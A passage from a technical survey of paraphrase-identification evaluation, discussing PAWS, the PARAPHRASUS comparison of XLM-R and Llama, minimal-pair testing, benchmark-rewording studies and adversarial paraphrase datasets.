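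| ANLI | 0 | 7.2 | 13.0 | 1.2 |
| XNLI | 0 | 26.7 | 12.3 | 1.4 |
| STS | 0 | 46.6 | 12.9 | 2.4 |
| SICK | 0 | 37.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| TRUE | 100 | 31.4 | 9.0 | 34.7 |
| SIMP | 100 | 5.3 | 14.7 | 47.3 |
| Overall (E) | 49.2 | 27.5 | 20.9 | 27.9 |

On PAWS-X, XLM-R made about a third as many errors as Llama with the plain prompt, and Llama did no better than always answering "no". Over all ten datasets, the same Llama setup beat XLM-R by 6.6 points.

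The drop in XLM-R's performance is larger than the table suggests. Its 15.2% error rate on PAWS-X is an average over seven languages, six of which it had not been trained on for this task. In English its error rate was only 6.15%, which is about the share of pairs that may be mislabeled. Apart from XNLI, the other eight datasets are all in English, and its error rate was above 30% on six of them.

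XLM-R was much worse than Llama at telling paraphrases from dissimilar pairs. It accepted 68.6% of the certain paraphrases in TRUE, but also 46.6% of the STS pairs rated 3 or lower, a difference of 22 points. Llama accepted 91.0% and 12.9%, a difference of 78 points.

Liu and Soh found that models trained on MRPC did poorly on PAWS, but they did not test the reverse. In PARAPHRASUS, XLM-R trained on PAWS had an error of 33.4% on MRPC, where a program that always answered "yes" would have an error of 33.0%. PAWS training alone evidently did little to help the model with the looser and more varied paraphrases in news reports.

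The STS-H results are harder to interpret. XLM-R's answers agreed with the human annotators' about as often as chance would predict, but Llama's agreement was low too. Every method in the study made more errors than a program that always answered "no", which would be 68% accurate. Michail and colleagues describe the methods as reaching a plateau at about 60% accuracy.

XLM-R did have the lowest error of any method on SIMP, and on ANLI it did better than Llama with the plain prompt. But ANLI pairs a passage of several sentences with a single sentence. A model trained on PAWS, where the two sentences are about equally long, may correctly reject such pairs only because their lengths differ.

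Michail and colleagues write that XLM-R ranks second to last of the seven methods they tested, but their table shows it tied for fourth with one of the Llama setups. The ranking in the text is probably left over from the first version, of September 2024, which listed totals of 24.6 and 24.4 for two Llama setups. Those totals don't match the averages printed beside them, which give 27.5 and 29.6, the figures in the later table.

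### Llama's strictness and its prompt

Llama's errors on PAWS came mostly from labelling non-paraphrases as paraphrases. With the plain prompt, it labelled 79% of the English training pairs as paraphrases, although only 44% are, so at least 35% of all the pairs were wrongly accepted. Its total error on the English test pairs was 34.75%. If it answered in the same proportions there, nearly all its mistakes were false acceptances and it recognised almost every real paraphrase. Random answers with 79% "yes" would be wrong about 53% of the time. Llama could therefore distinguish many of the English paraphrases from non-paraphrases, but it applied a much looser standard than the annotators did.

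Changing the prompt moved that line. Besides the two wordings in the table, Michail and colleagues tried a third, which asked whether the sentences were "expressing the same content". They also repeated all three prompts with four labelled PAWS pairs as examples, two paraphrases and two non-paraphrases.

| Question in the prompt | PAWS examples | PAWS-X | Sets with no paraphrases | Sets with only paraphrases | Overall |
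|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "paraphrases" | none | 44.7 | 9.3 | 11.8 | 20.9 |
| "paraphrases" | four | 39.0 | 2.1 | 31.6 | 24.2 |
| "expressing the same content" | none | 38.1 | 1.6 | 36.4 | 25.7 |
| "expressing the same content" | four | 33.2 | 0.8 | 48.2 | 29.6 |
| "semantically equivalent" | none | 40.7 | 1.2 | 41.0 | 27.9 |
| "semantically equivalent" | four | 34.1 | 1.0 | 41.2 | 27.5 |

The setups with the lowest and highest error on PAWS-X switched places when ranked by overall error. PAWS examples improved the PAWS-X result for each of the three questions, but with the plain prompt they made Llama miss almost three times as many pairs that were certain to be paraphrases.

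Without examples, Llama made some of the same mistakes with all three prompts. It rejected "The girl was saddened by the disaster" as a paraphrase of "The disaster saddened the girl", and "The boy looked the answer up" as a paraphrase of "The boy looked up the answer". It also accepted a pair in which one sentence denies that a coming threat was from sleeper cells and the other calls sleeper cells the only significant threat. But in 92% of the cases where at least one setup was wrong, at least one other was right.

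### Adding easy non-paraphrases

Michail and colleagues suspected that XLM-R had learned patterns specific to the adversarial pairs. They made the training data less adversarial by replacing one sentence in some of the non-paraphrase pairs with a random sentence from the training set. This didn't change the proportions of the two labels.

| Non-paraphrases made easy | PAWS-X | Sets with no paraphrases | Sets with only paraphrases | Overall |
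|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2 | 30.0 | 18.3 | 27.5 |
| 25% | 15.1 | 27.0 | 18.0 | 26.3 |
| 50% | 15.9 | 38.1 | 8.4 | 27.2 |
| 75% | 18.0 | 69.1 | 3.2 | 36.8 |

The overall error fell by 1.2 points when a quarter of the non-paraphrases were replaced. This is weak evidence of an improvement, because Michail and colleagues noticed that results on PARAPHRASUS varied considerably between training runs that differed only in their random starting point. They averaged several high-performing versions of the model to reduce this variation, but don't report how large it was.

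The effect of replacing three quarters is too large to put down to chance. The model trained on more unrelated pairs accepted more false paraphrases, including 85.3% of the dissimilar STS pairs. This is probably because most non-paraphrases in the new training data had nothing in common, so XLM-R could usually label a pair correctly by checking whether the sentences were on the same subject. That check fails on STS and SICK, where dissimilar pairs often share a subject. Tested on PAWS-X alone, the model would have looked only slightly worse, because its error there rose by less than three points, presumably because about 6,900 of the original non-paraphrases were still in the training data.

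### Relabelling the training pairs

Poor labels in PAWS could also have caused the trouble. To test this, Michail and colleagues kept the PAWS training pairs but replaced the human labels with Llama's answers. Three versions each used the answers to one of the three questions, and a fourth counted a pair as a paraphrase only if all three answers were "yes".

| Source of the labels | Labelled as paraphrases | PAWS-X | Sets with no paraphrases | Sets with only paraphrases | Overall |
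|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44% | 15.2 | 30.0 | 18.3 | 27.5 |
| Llama, "paraphrases" | 79% | 45.0 | 79.0 | 13.0 | 46.4 |
| Llama, "semantically equivalent" | 59% | 34.1 | 62.4 | 14.1 | 39.5 |
| Llama, "expressing the same content" | 56% | 30.0 | 51.2 | 18.8 | 36.6 |
| Llama, all three | 50% | 28.4 | 39.6 | 24.4 | 34.3 |

The overall error rose in every version. Michail and colleagues conclude that the original labels are mostly good, although they found a few that looked wrong. In one pair labelled as different, the first sentence has 568 "wz.1902 guns in the Polish inventory" and the second has 568 Polish guns in "the inventory of wz. 1902". Llama accepted the pair as paraphrases with every prompt, perhaps because it recognised wz. 1902 as a type of gun. But read literally, the second sentence makes wz. 1902 the owner of the guns, so the human label is defensible.

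The experiment also suggests that PAWS pairs teach a model little about rejecting ordinary non-paraphrases, because PAWS contains hardly any. XLM-R trained on Llama's answers to PAWS pairs under the plain prompt made about as many errors on PAWS-X as Llama did (45.0% against 44.7%), but on the sets with no paraphrases its error was 79.0%, against only 9.3% for Llama. The high proportion of "yes" labels must also have contributed to XLM-R's error on these sets, since the error was lower in the versions with fewer of them.

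### Possible causes

Michail and colleagues say they cannot definitively explain why XLM-R generalised poorly. They speculate that it overfitted to the way the adversarial pairs were made. Their results allow a rough comparison of four explanations, which may all be partly true.

The narrow range of wording in PAWS best explains the paraphrases that XLM-R missed in TRUE. One pair in TRUE is "The game continued although it rained" and "The game continued despite the rain". The cosine of their word counts is 0.58, far below the 0.9 that PAWS required of its back-translations, so XLM-R's training included few such changes. But XLM-R accepted nearly 95% of the SIMP pairs, which are also reworded. Llama, which was not trained on PAWS, still rejected a simple passive, so a model can fail on such pairs for other reasons too.

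A lack of training pairs with intermediate similarity would explain the false positives. Since most PAWS non-paraphrases come from swaps, XLM-R saw few pairs that share a topic but give different information. The random replacements did not add such pairs, only pairs of unrelated sentences. A better test would add pairs with intermediate ratings from STS or SICK to the training data and measure the effect on the other datasets.

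Training on yes-or-no labels may contribute to this problem on any dataset. Peng, Weir and Weeds point out in *Testing Paraphrase Models on Recognising Sentence Pairs* that applications often have to find the closest paraphrase among candidates that share different amounts of meaning with the target. A model trained only on those labels may not rank the candidates well.

An artefact of PAWS could produce the same false positives. PAWS pairs with a replaced word and no swap usually come from back-translation, and so are paraphrases. XLM-R may have learned to label a pair a paraphrase unless it detected a swap. It would then give that label to "A woman riding a brown horse" and "A girl riding a brown horse", an STS-H pair that both annotators rejected. The published error rates can't confirm this, but Michail and colleagues have released the models' individual predictions, so researchers could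 check whether XLM-R's false positives are mostly pairs without a swap.

Differences in what counts as a paraphrase explain much of Llama's behaviour and some of the results on the mixed datasets. MRPC and STS-H, for example, have conflicting standards. The public copy of STS-H, *sts h paraphrase detection* (Michail, Clematide and Opitz, 2025), includes two reports that shares of Mandalay closed down eight cents at $29.42. One adds that this was before the earnings announcement, the other that it was on Thursday. Both annotators rejected the pair, whereas MRPC's judges accepted many like it. Llama's results reflected this difference when the question changed from "paraphrases" to "semantically equivalent". Its error fell from 56.2% to 37.6% on STS-H but rose from 23.6% to 45.9% on MRPC.

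The STS-H labels are not perfectly consistent either. Both annotators accepted "This is not a good idea" and "This sound like a very bad idea" as paraphrases. But the final label for "It's not a good idea" and "I do not think it's a good idea" is "not a paraphrase", although the semantics specialist had accepted that pair.

But a stricter or looser standard can't explain XLM-R's results as a whole. XLM-R accepted almost half of the dissimilar STS pairs, which a strict model would reject, and rejected almost a third of the plain paraphrases in TRUE, which a lenient model would accept. The lack of ordinary non-paraphrases in PAWS, perhaps together with a shortcut based on word swaps, fits these results better.

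### PAWS as training data

Michail and colleagues conclude that "good performance on PAWSX does not always mean strong generalization" in detecting paraphrases. Their conclusion combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that a model trained on PAWS generalises badly, and the second is that a PAWS score poorly predicts a model's general ability.

The evidence that XLM-R generalises poorly when trained on PAWS alone is strong. The errors are large, they occur on datasets from several sources, and neither change to the training data removed them. However, Michail and colleagues did not train the same encoder on MRPC, QQP or another paraphrase dataset for comparison. Any single dataset might prepare a model badly for the other nine, in which case PAWS would not be unusual. They also did not mix PAWS with ordinary paraphrase data, which Zhang and colleagues had done with QQP.

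*Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (Habibullah, Alshiekh and colleagues, 2026), a study of mathematics problems, has some of the missing controls. It examines a benchmark in which a program has to find another statement of the same problem among 117,088 documents. A language model wrote the correct documents and some near-misses, which are copies of the original with a small edit that changes the problem. Like the foils in PAWS, the near-misses resemble the original more closely than many true matches do.

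Habibullah and colleagues trained the same small model on two sets of 6,145 examples from the same source problems. They made one set with the benchmark's published prompt. For the other, an algebra program made small changes to the formulas and checked whether the problem was still equivalent. They tested the models on the benchmark and on competition problems that people had printed twice, either in the same language or in two languages. The table gives the percentage of searches in which the correct document ranked first.

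| Training | Benchmark, easiest level | Same problem in two languages | Same problem reprinted in one language |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 84.7 | 62.4 |
| Algebra-checked pairs | 17.1 | 56.5 | 51.3 |
| Pairs made with the benchmark's prompt | 62.4 | 66.3 | 46.3 |

Training on pairs built like those in the test raised the model's benchmark score by 54 points but made it worse at finding real duplicates. Both training sets were only in English, which may have damaged the model's ability to match texts across languages, but it also got worse at matching reprints in a single language.

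Another of their comparisons is closer to PAWS. A model trained on reworded problems alone found more of the cross-language duplicates than the untrained model did, but it scored zero on the benchmark's hardest level, where the near-misses rank above the heavily reworded answers. Adding near-misses to its training raised that score to about 10% but lowered its score on the cross-language duplicates by 15.8 points. Training on minimal edits can therefore reduce a model's general ability. However, ranking mathematical documents is a different task from judging two sentences, and Habibullah and colleagues found such a trade-off clearly in only one of the three benchmarks they examined.

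### PAWS as a predictor

The evidence that a PAWS score is a bad predictor is much weaker. XLM-R beat Llama on PAWS-X and lost to it overall, but XLM-R had been trained on PAWS and Llama had not. This shows that PAWS scores can't be used to rank a model trained on PAWS against one that wasn't. The study included only one model not trained on PAWS, so it doesn't show whether the scores can be used to rank such models against each other, which is how researchers mostly use PAWS-X with large language models today.

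The six Llama setups are no substitute, because they all use the same model. They do show that changing the prompt alone can move a PAWS-X score by more than 11 points. Compressing Llama to four bits may have lowered its accuracy, and models released since 2024 are far stronger.

Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues compared more models in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025), though on natural language inference. They fine-tuned seven models from two families, OPT and OLMo2, on 128 examples from either MultiNLI or SNLI, and tested them on seven other datasets, including PAWS. After training on MultiNLI, the largest OPT model beat the smallest OLMo2 model by about 20 points on both SNLI and SciTail, a set of science questions, but on PAWS the OPT model scored 48.6% and the OLMo2 model 59.1%.

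Some models are better than others, so Boglioni and colleagues also looked at how each model's scores changed during training. At every stage, they predicted the score on each outside dataset from the score on the dataset the model was training on, and recorded how far the actual score was above or below the prediction. If two test sets measured the same kind of generalisation, these differences should rise and fall together. They did for some combinations of model and test sets, but for others one rose as the other fell, with no consistent pattern.

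They recommend using several test sets, and PARAPHRASUS is based on the same reasoning. The PAWS correlations for OPT models mean little, because those models scored between 46% and 51% and much of the variation could be noise. The OLMo2 results are better evidence. The largest OLMo2 model had the highest score on PAWS, ANLI and two other test sets, so a PAWS score has some use as a guide to other abilities.

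Testing stronger models on PARAPHRASUS could settle much of this, but no such results seem to have been published. Michail and colleagues' repository contains a setup for Llama 3.3 70B, a model almost nine times as large as the one in the paper, but lists no scores for it. Zha and colleagues mention the benchmark only as related work. A useful next experiment would be to give a range of current models the same prompts and compare their rankings on PAWS-X with their rankings on the other nine datasets.

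## Test wording and the wording met in use

A PAWS score is based on sentences that programs and annotators prepared for a test, but people who rely on the score usually want to know how a model will handle other sentences. Researchers have examined this problem on other tasks. Some compared a translation system's choices between prepared sentences with what it writes on its own. Others reworded well-known benchmarks and retested language models on them.

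### Choosing a sentence and writing one

In contrastive evaluation, the method behind the grammar benchmark BLiMP, a model passes if it considers the correct sentence of a minimal pair more probable than the faulty one. With a translation system, both sentences are translations of the same source, and the usual score is an average over the words or word pieces of the translation:

score(Y|X) = (1/|Y|) × Σ log p(yᵢ | X, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

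X is the source, Y is the translation and |Y| is its length. Accuracy is the percentage of pairs in which the correct translation has the higher score.

In use, however, a translation system writes its own sentence instead of choosing between two given ones. To find out whether such choices predict what a system writes, Vamvas and Sennrich (2021), in *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*, tested English–German systems for two errors that they hardly ever make. These are using the vague noun "Ding" ("thing") in place of a specific noun, and using the genitive after prepositions that require the dative, which people do when they try too hard to be correct. If contrastive evaluation suggests that a system makes either error, the result is a false positive. For comparison, they also tested two errors that translation systems do make, dropping the negative prefix "un-" and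 leaving out a clause.

The researchers tested large systems with 270 million parameters and small ones with 51 million. The small systems were trained on the large ones' translations, a method called distillation. The researchers first made pairs in the usual way, by introducing faults into human translations. They then had four commercial services translate the same English sentences and introduced the same faults into those translations. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three systems of each size.

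| Fault | Large, human text | Large, machine text | Distilled, human text | Distilled, machine text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ding" for a noun | 99.1 | 99.9 | 94.7 | 98.7 |
| Wrong genitive | 95.4 | 99.9 | 91.2 | 99.6 |
| "un-" dropped | 94.0 | 96.7 | 78.3 | 93.9 |
| Clause left out | 75.5 | 87.7 | 71.3 | 86.3 |

With human translations, the distilled systems preferred the wrong genitive in 8.8% of pairs and "Ding" in 5.3%. With machine translations, these figures fell to 0.4% and 1.3%. A researcher who tested only with human translations might mistakenly conclude that distillation teaches bad German. The choice of text also affected the results for a real fault. On the "un-" pairs, the distilled systems trailed the large ones by almost 16 points with human text but by less than three with machine text.

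One published pair shows how a false positive arises. The source sentence is about a committee that wanted to vote on an appointment. The human translator used "Personalie" for "appointment", while the system's translation has the more predictable "Ernennung". The table gives a distilled system's scores, where a number closer to zero means a more probable sentence.

| Translation | Correct version | Version with "Ding" |
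|---|---|---|
| Human | −3.61 | −2.34 |
| Machine | −0.09 | −1.25 |

In the human translation, the system scores "Ding" higher than the unusual word "Personalie". But it would produce neither version, since its own translation scores higher still, at −0.09. Vamvas and Sennrich measured how far the system's own translation scored above the higher-scoring sentence in each pair, across whole test sets. For the distilled systems, the average gap was 2.5 to 2.8 with human text and 0.7 to 1.1 with machine text. These systems were trained only on machine translations, which helps explain why they made more errors with human text.

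Vamvas and Sennrich conclude that results on minimal pairs predict a model's general behaviour only if researchers have good reason to expect the fault they are testing for and the test sentences resemble those the model will deal with in use. Their test set, DistilLingEval, is based on machine translations and covers eight types of error. A leading translation system of the time chose correctly in at least 99.8% of the pairs for seven of the types, but in only 87.1% of those with a missing clause, so the set still detects a fault that systems have.

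Easier sentences could explain part of the improvement. The researchers dropped machine translations they could not check automatically, and machine translations often avoid difficult constructions. Where a human translator wrote that Judah lost its land "mitsamt dem Tempel" ("along with the temple"), a commercial service wrote "und seinen Tempel" ("and its temple"), which has no preposition to get wrong. The genitive set shrank from 3,404 pairs to 635. But the "Ding" set stayed about the same size, with more than 18,600 pairs in each version, and the distilled systems' errors fell by three quarters there too.

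A paraphrase detector labels sentences it didn't write, both in PAWS and in use, so the gap between choosing a sentence and writing one doesn't affect PAWS. Test sentences should still resemble those met in use, but for a detector this leads to different advice. Vamvas and Sennrich recommend machine-generated text because a translation system builds each sentence on its own earlier words. A detector on a question-and-answer site compares questions that people wrote, so its test should consist of such questions, whereas in PAWS a program produced at least one sentence of every pair.

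### Many sentences from few templates

A program generated BLiMP's 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs by filling templates with words. In *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023) argue that the pairs in a set all have essentially the same structure, so a simple rule about word positions can often solve the whole set.

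Six of the sets test whether a verb agrees with its subject. In four of them, the verb comes directly after the subject. In the other two, another noun comes between them, but the subject is always the first noun in the sentence. A model can therefore succeed by making the verb agree with the first noun, without identifying the subject.

The researchers wrote one simple rule for each set. The rules chose the right sentence in 84.35% of pairs on average, where guessing would give 50%, and got every pair right in 14 of the 67 sets. On Zorro, a similar benchmark with a child's vocabulary, such rules reached 93.97%. One of them is to choose the sentence whose third-to-last word is "the".

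The result shows that a model can score well on much of BLiMP without analysing sentence structure. It doesn't show that language models use such rules, and Vázquez Martínez and colleagues don't claim that they do. They wrote the rules after studying the sets, whereas a model would have to learn all of them from ordinary text.

They recommend LI-Adger, a collection with fewer sentences but more structures. It contains 519 types of sentence from a linguistics journal and a textbook, with eight handwritten examples of each and ratings from many people. The eight examples share a structure but differ in wording, so their ratings should be similar. Within a type, people's ratings varied by 0.288 standard deviations on average, while those of the neural models varied by 0.451 to 0.554. Changing the words evidently affected the models more than it affected people. However, the ratings of a crude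 model based on three-word sequences varied by only 0.331, so stable ratings alone are not evidence of grammatical knowledge.

PAWS has far more varied structures than BLiMP, but it too is less varied than its number of pairs suggests, because most of its foils come from word swapping.

### Rewording existing benchmarks

Researchers have tested more directly how wording affects language models by rewording benchmarks while trying to keep their meaning. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, did this with three benchmarks and 23 models with about 0.3 to 235 billion parameters. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects. SQuAD has questions whose answers appear in a passage given with them. AMEGA has open questions about clinical cases, and a language model marks the answers against medical guidelines.

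To change the vocabulary, they had Llama 3.3 70B replace words with synonyms throughout each item. They told it to preserve the meaning and the technical terms, and in SQuAD also to leave the answer in the passage unchanged. To change the syntax, they used a parser to find the subject, object and other parts of each sentence. They then used rules to determine which of eight transformations, such as turning an active sentence into a passive one, were possible, and Llama applied one of them to the main clause.

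All 23 models answered both versions zero-shot. The table gives the average loss and Kendall's τ, which compares the models' rankings on the original and reworded benchmarks. τ is the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that reverse it.

| Benchmark | Loss with new words | Loss with new syntax | τ with new words | τ with new syntax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (accuracy) | 7.72 points | 1.64 points | 0.98 | 0.99 |
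| SQuAD (F1 for words in the answer) | 3.38 points | 2.72 points | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| AMEGA (score out of 50) | 1.25 points | 0.54 points | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Kostić and colleagues conclude that models depend more on particular words than on grammatical structure. But the two kinds of rewording also differ in how much they change. In their MMLU example, the vocabulary rewording changes the question and all four answers, while the syntax rewording changes only the question. A fairer comparison would have both kinds change a similar amount.

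The changes of vocabulary may also have damaged some questions. The researchers relied on instructions and rules to preserve the meaning and report no human check of the results. Their own MMLU example asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The correct answer changes from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities", which might make a psychology student hesitate too. The original phrase is the name of Maslow's theory, the sort of term Llama was instructed to keep.

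Damaged questions could also explain why larger models lost more on MMLU, where the correlation between size and loss was 0.84. Suppose the rewording made 16% of the questions unanswerable, so that every model had to guess among four options. A model that scored 86.1% on the original would then lose about 9.8 points, and one that scored 38.8% would lose about 2.2. The two models with those scores actually lost 9.7 and 2.7 points. The calculation shows that the larger models may have lost more because they had more correct answers to lose. It doesn't prove that the questions were faulty, since intact but confusing questions could produce the same pattern. On SQuAD and AMEGA, larger models tended to lose less.

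Kostić and colleagues also call benchmark rankings brittle, but their figures only partly support this. The 23 models form 253 pairs. A τ of 0.98 means that about three pairs changed order, and a τ of 0.87 means about 16 did. GPT-4.1-Nano fell from eighth to twelfth on SQuAD, where models in the middle of the ranking had nearly equal scores. Rewording can therefore change which of two similar models ranks higher, but it rarely moves a weak model above a strong one.

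In a smaller experiment, *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, Navarro Carranza (2025) avoided the problem of altered answers by rewording only the questions in ARC, a multiple-choice test of school science. Two seven-billion-parameter models took turns, one rewording the questions and the other answering them.

| Model answering | Test | Questions | Original accuracy | Reworded accuracy | Drop |
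|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | ARC-Easy | 300 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ARC-Challenge | 299 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| Mistral-7B | ARC-Easy | 300 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Mistral-7B | ARC-Challenge | 299 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.06 |

The drops are about as large as those on MMLU, but they have a similar weakness. The automatic checks covered only whether each reworded question was long enough and differed from the original, and Navarro Carranza found some rewordings that added or omitted information. However, the program kept the original question whenever its rewordings repeatedly failed the checks, which would make the measured drop too small.

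Rigid scoring can also exaggerate the effect of wording. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on the same questions with twelve different sets of instructions. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points, when a program compared the probabilities of the answer options. The standard deviation was only half a point when another language model judged whether Gemma's written answers were correct. The rankings of the same four models under different instructions also agreed more closely, with the average rank correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

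Hua and colleagues changed the instructions and the answer format but not the questions, so their results don't refute the rewording studies. Human annotators who checked a sample of the answers also found that for 27% of the questions, a model was right with some instructions and wrong with others. Its average accuracy could stay almost constant because gains on some questions offset losses on others.

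### Effects that averages hide

Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Say It Another Way*, found that different kinds of rewording had offsetting effects. They had two language models reword MMLU and BBQ, a test of social bias, in five ways: changing prepositions, substituting synonyms, switching between active and passive voice, making the style more formal, and using African American English. They then tested nine other models.

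Llama 3 8B's accuracy on BBQ fell by an average of 0.12% of its original value over the five changes, but it rose by 1.92% with formal style and fell by 1.6% with synonyms. Results also varied by subject. Switching between active and passive voice lowered Gemma 3 12B's accuracy by 7.34% on BBQ questions about disability and raised it by 3.1% on those about sexual orientation. Both differences shrank when the researchers asked for paraphrases without specifying a type.

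The evidence is weakest for switching between active and passive voice, because the language models often changed something else instead. The researchers tested their automatic filter against human judgments of 4,452 paraphrases. People had approved only 43% of the active–passive rewordings that the filter accepted, compared with 93% of the formal-style ones. Some of the largest effects may therefore come from bad paraphrases.

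Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, checked meaning more carefully. They had GPT-4.1-mini reword questions from two factual and two mathematical benchmarks and kept only rewordings that shared less than 80% of their words with the original, whereas PAWS required back-translations to stay close to their sources. They then used GPT-4.1-mini to check that both versions asked for exactly the same information, and a second model had to classify each version as entailing the other. People who checked about 1,250 of the resulting pairs agreed on 92% to 98% of them, depending on the benchmark.

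Across 13 models, rewording the questions usually changed average accuracy by no more than five points, but individual answers changed much more. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, GPT-4.1 scored 94.0% with the original wording and 89.7% on average over all wordings. Its results varied between wordings for 15% of the problems. Within the Qwen 3 family, larger models and models that wrote out their reasoning first were more consistent, though neither size nor reasoning eliminated the inconsistency.

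Models look far less stable when they get credit for a question only if they answer every wording of it correctly. Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, applied this standard to each original question and about 20 rewordings of it, and Phi-4's score on GSM8K fell from 93.4% to 38.2%. A low failure rate per rewording could produce a drop this large. If each of 20 rewordings independently caused the model to miss 4.4% of the questions it had originally answered correctly, it would still answer about 41% of those questions correctly in every wording, which is close to the share observed here.

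A few faulty rewordings per question could therefore account for much of the drop, and Thakur and colleagues used only language models to check them. The most damaging type of rewording splits a problem into smaller questions, and it reduced the number of correct answers by 48.9%. In their example, the original problem states that the third of four books is 5 mm thinner than the second, but the excerpt they print from the reworded version asks how much thinner it is. Phi-4 replied that it had too little information, which is correct if the full reworded version also leaves out the measurement.

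*JudgeSense* (2026) points out that a model can give different answers to the same prompt, so counting disagreements between two wordings mixes this noise with sensitivity to wording. Kostić, Faghih, Thakur and their colleagues all reduced the noise by having models always choose the most probable next word. A better control would be to repeat the original question as often as the reworded ones and compare the two rates of disagreement.

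Rewording doesn't always have a measurable effect. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) compared 262 decision problems with reworded versions that kept the facts and the order of the options. The rewording caused no statistically reliable change in how often four models chose to attend first to a living being rather than an object.

### Noticing changes of meaning and ignoring changes of wording

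PAWS mainly tests whether a model notices a change of meaning when the wording stays similar, while the rewording studies test whether a model's answers stay constant when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. The table shows which combinations of wording and meaning each kind of test covers.

| | Similar wording | Different wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | PAWS paraphrases | rewording studies |
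| Different meaning | PAWS foils | neither |

A system that handles rewording well may still miss changes in meaning, and vice versa. A flight search that returned the same results for every request would be unaffected by rewording, but it would give the same results for "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". A search that treated any difference in wording as a new request would separate those two, but it would also treat "New York" and "NYC" as different places. The paraphrases in PAWS are too similar in wording to test thoroughly for this second fault.

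The rewording studies have the opposite gap, because they contain no foils. The smallest model Kostić and colleagues tested, Gemma 3 270M, lost no accuracy on the reworded MMLU, but it had scored only 13.3% on the original. For models that match pictures with captions, *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) addresses this gap by using one measure for how much a caption's score changes when it is reworded and others for whether the score falls when the caption becomes false.

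The tasks also differ, because a model compares two sentences side by side in PAWS but answers one version at a time in a rewording study. A model can recognise that two questions are equivalent and still answer them differently. In the experiment by Faghih and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini had approved every rewording as equivalent to the original. When it was tested itself, its results still varied between wordings for 16% of the GSM8K problems and 25% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

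Training a model to ignore changes in wording can make it worse at noticing changes in meaning. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, call a model fickle if it changes its answer when the meaning stays the same, and obstinate if it keeps its answer when the meaning changes. They tested fickleness by replacing words with synonyms, and obstinacy by replacing one word with its opposite. In one Quora pair, a question about the difference between analog and digital systems became one about their "sameness", but BERT still labelled the two questions duplicates.

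The table gives the percentage of such attacks that succeeded on MultiNLI, the natural language inference dataset, after three kinds of training.

| Model | Training | Synonym attacks | Antonym attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | ordinary | 36.6 | 57.5 |
| BERT | with synonyms | 10.6 | 63.3 |
| BERT | with synonyms and antonyms | 25.7 | 34.3 |
| RoBERTa | ordinary | 30.9 | 55.9 |
| RoBERTa | with synonyms | 10.0 | 67.2 |
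| RoBERTa | with synonyms and antonyms | 27.5 | 33.0 |

Training with random synonyms made both models much less fickle but more obstinate, and Chen and colleagues found the same trade-off on Quora questions. Training that also used antonyms reduced both faults compared with ordinary training, but it protected less well against synonym attacks than training with synonyms alone. The exact rates are uncertain because a program chose the replacement words, and a synonym it chose can change a sentence's meaning, while an antonym doesn't always change the correct label.

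## Other ways to build hard pairs: human rewriting and edits to meaning graphs

In PAWS, both the paraphrases and the non-paraphrases share nearly all their words, so word overlap doesn't predict the label. A test could also combine non-paraphrases that share most of their words with paraphrases that share few, so that judging by word overlap would give the wrong answer. Since 2020, researchers have tried to widen the wording or the range of edits. Experts have edited sentences by hand, paid writers have reworded them, and programs have edited graphs of their meaning or prompted language models to rewrite them.

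### Experts editing test items

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed that dataset builders should also edit some of their test items, each just enough to change the correct answer. The edited versions of an item are its contrast set. In one item, an astronaut followed a normal progression "once she was picked" by NASA. The edited version has "before she was picked", which reverses the order of events.

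Models scored 4.6 to 25.7 points lower on contrast sets, which are made of edited test items, than on the original items. The sets covered ten datasets, none of which tests paraphrase identification. A stricter measure, consistency, gives a model credit only if it gets the original and all its edited versions right. On a dataset of sentences about pairs of photographs, a model scored 76.4% on the original items and 61.1% on the edited ones, but its consistency was 30.1%. People's scores on four of the datasets fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points, so the edits had not simply made the items harder for everyone.

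An expert can make any change that matters, while word swapping can only exchange words of the same type. Editing took one to three minutes per example for most datasets. For PAWS, judging meaning alone took about two minutes per pair (five people at 24 seconds each), but the judges didn't have to be experts. The main drawback is that an edited item keeps most of the original's wording, so a contrast set made from PAWS would cover about as narrow a range of phrasing as PAWS does.

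Gardner and colleagues kept models out of the editing because a model could bias the items towards its own faults. They also doubted that programs could make such edits, since a program that reliably changes the correct answer must usually be able to do the task already. Most automatic methods since then use a second model to check the results, which only partly answers this objection.

### Paying people for paraphrases with few shared words

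Nighojkar and Licato (2021), in *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task*, looked for pairs of sentences that mean the same thing but are worded very differently. To pass, a pair must meet the strict definition of a paraphrase, which is that each sentence entails the other, as predicted by a natural language inference model. It must also score 0.5 or lower on BLEURT, a model trained on human ratings to measure how similar two texts are, whose scores usually fall between −2.2 and 1.1.

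They recruited writers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and paid them in dollars by this formula:

reward = m / (1 + e^(5b))²

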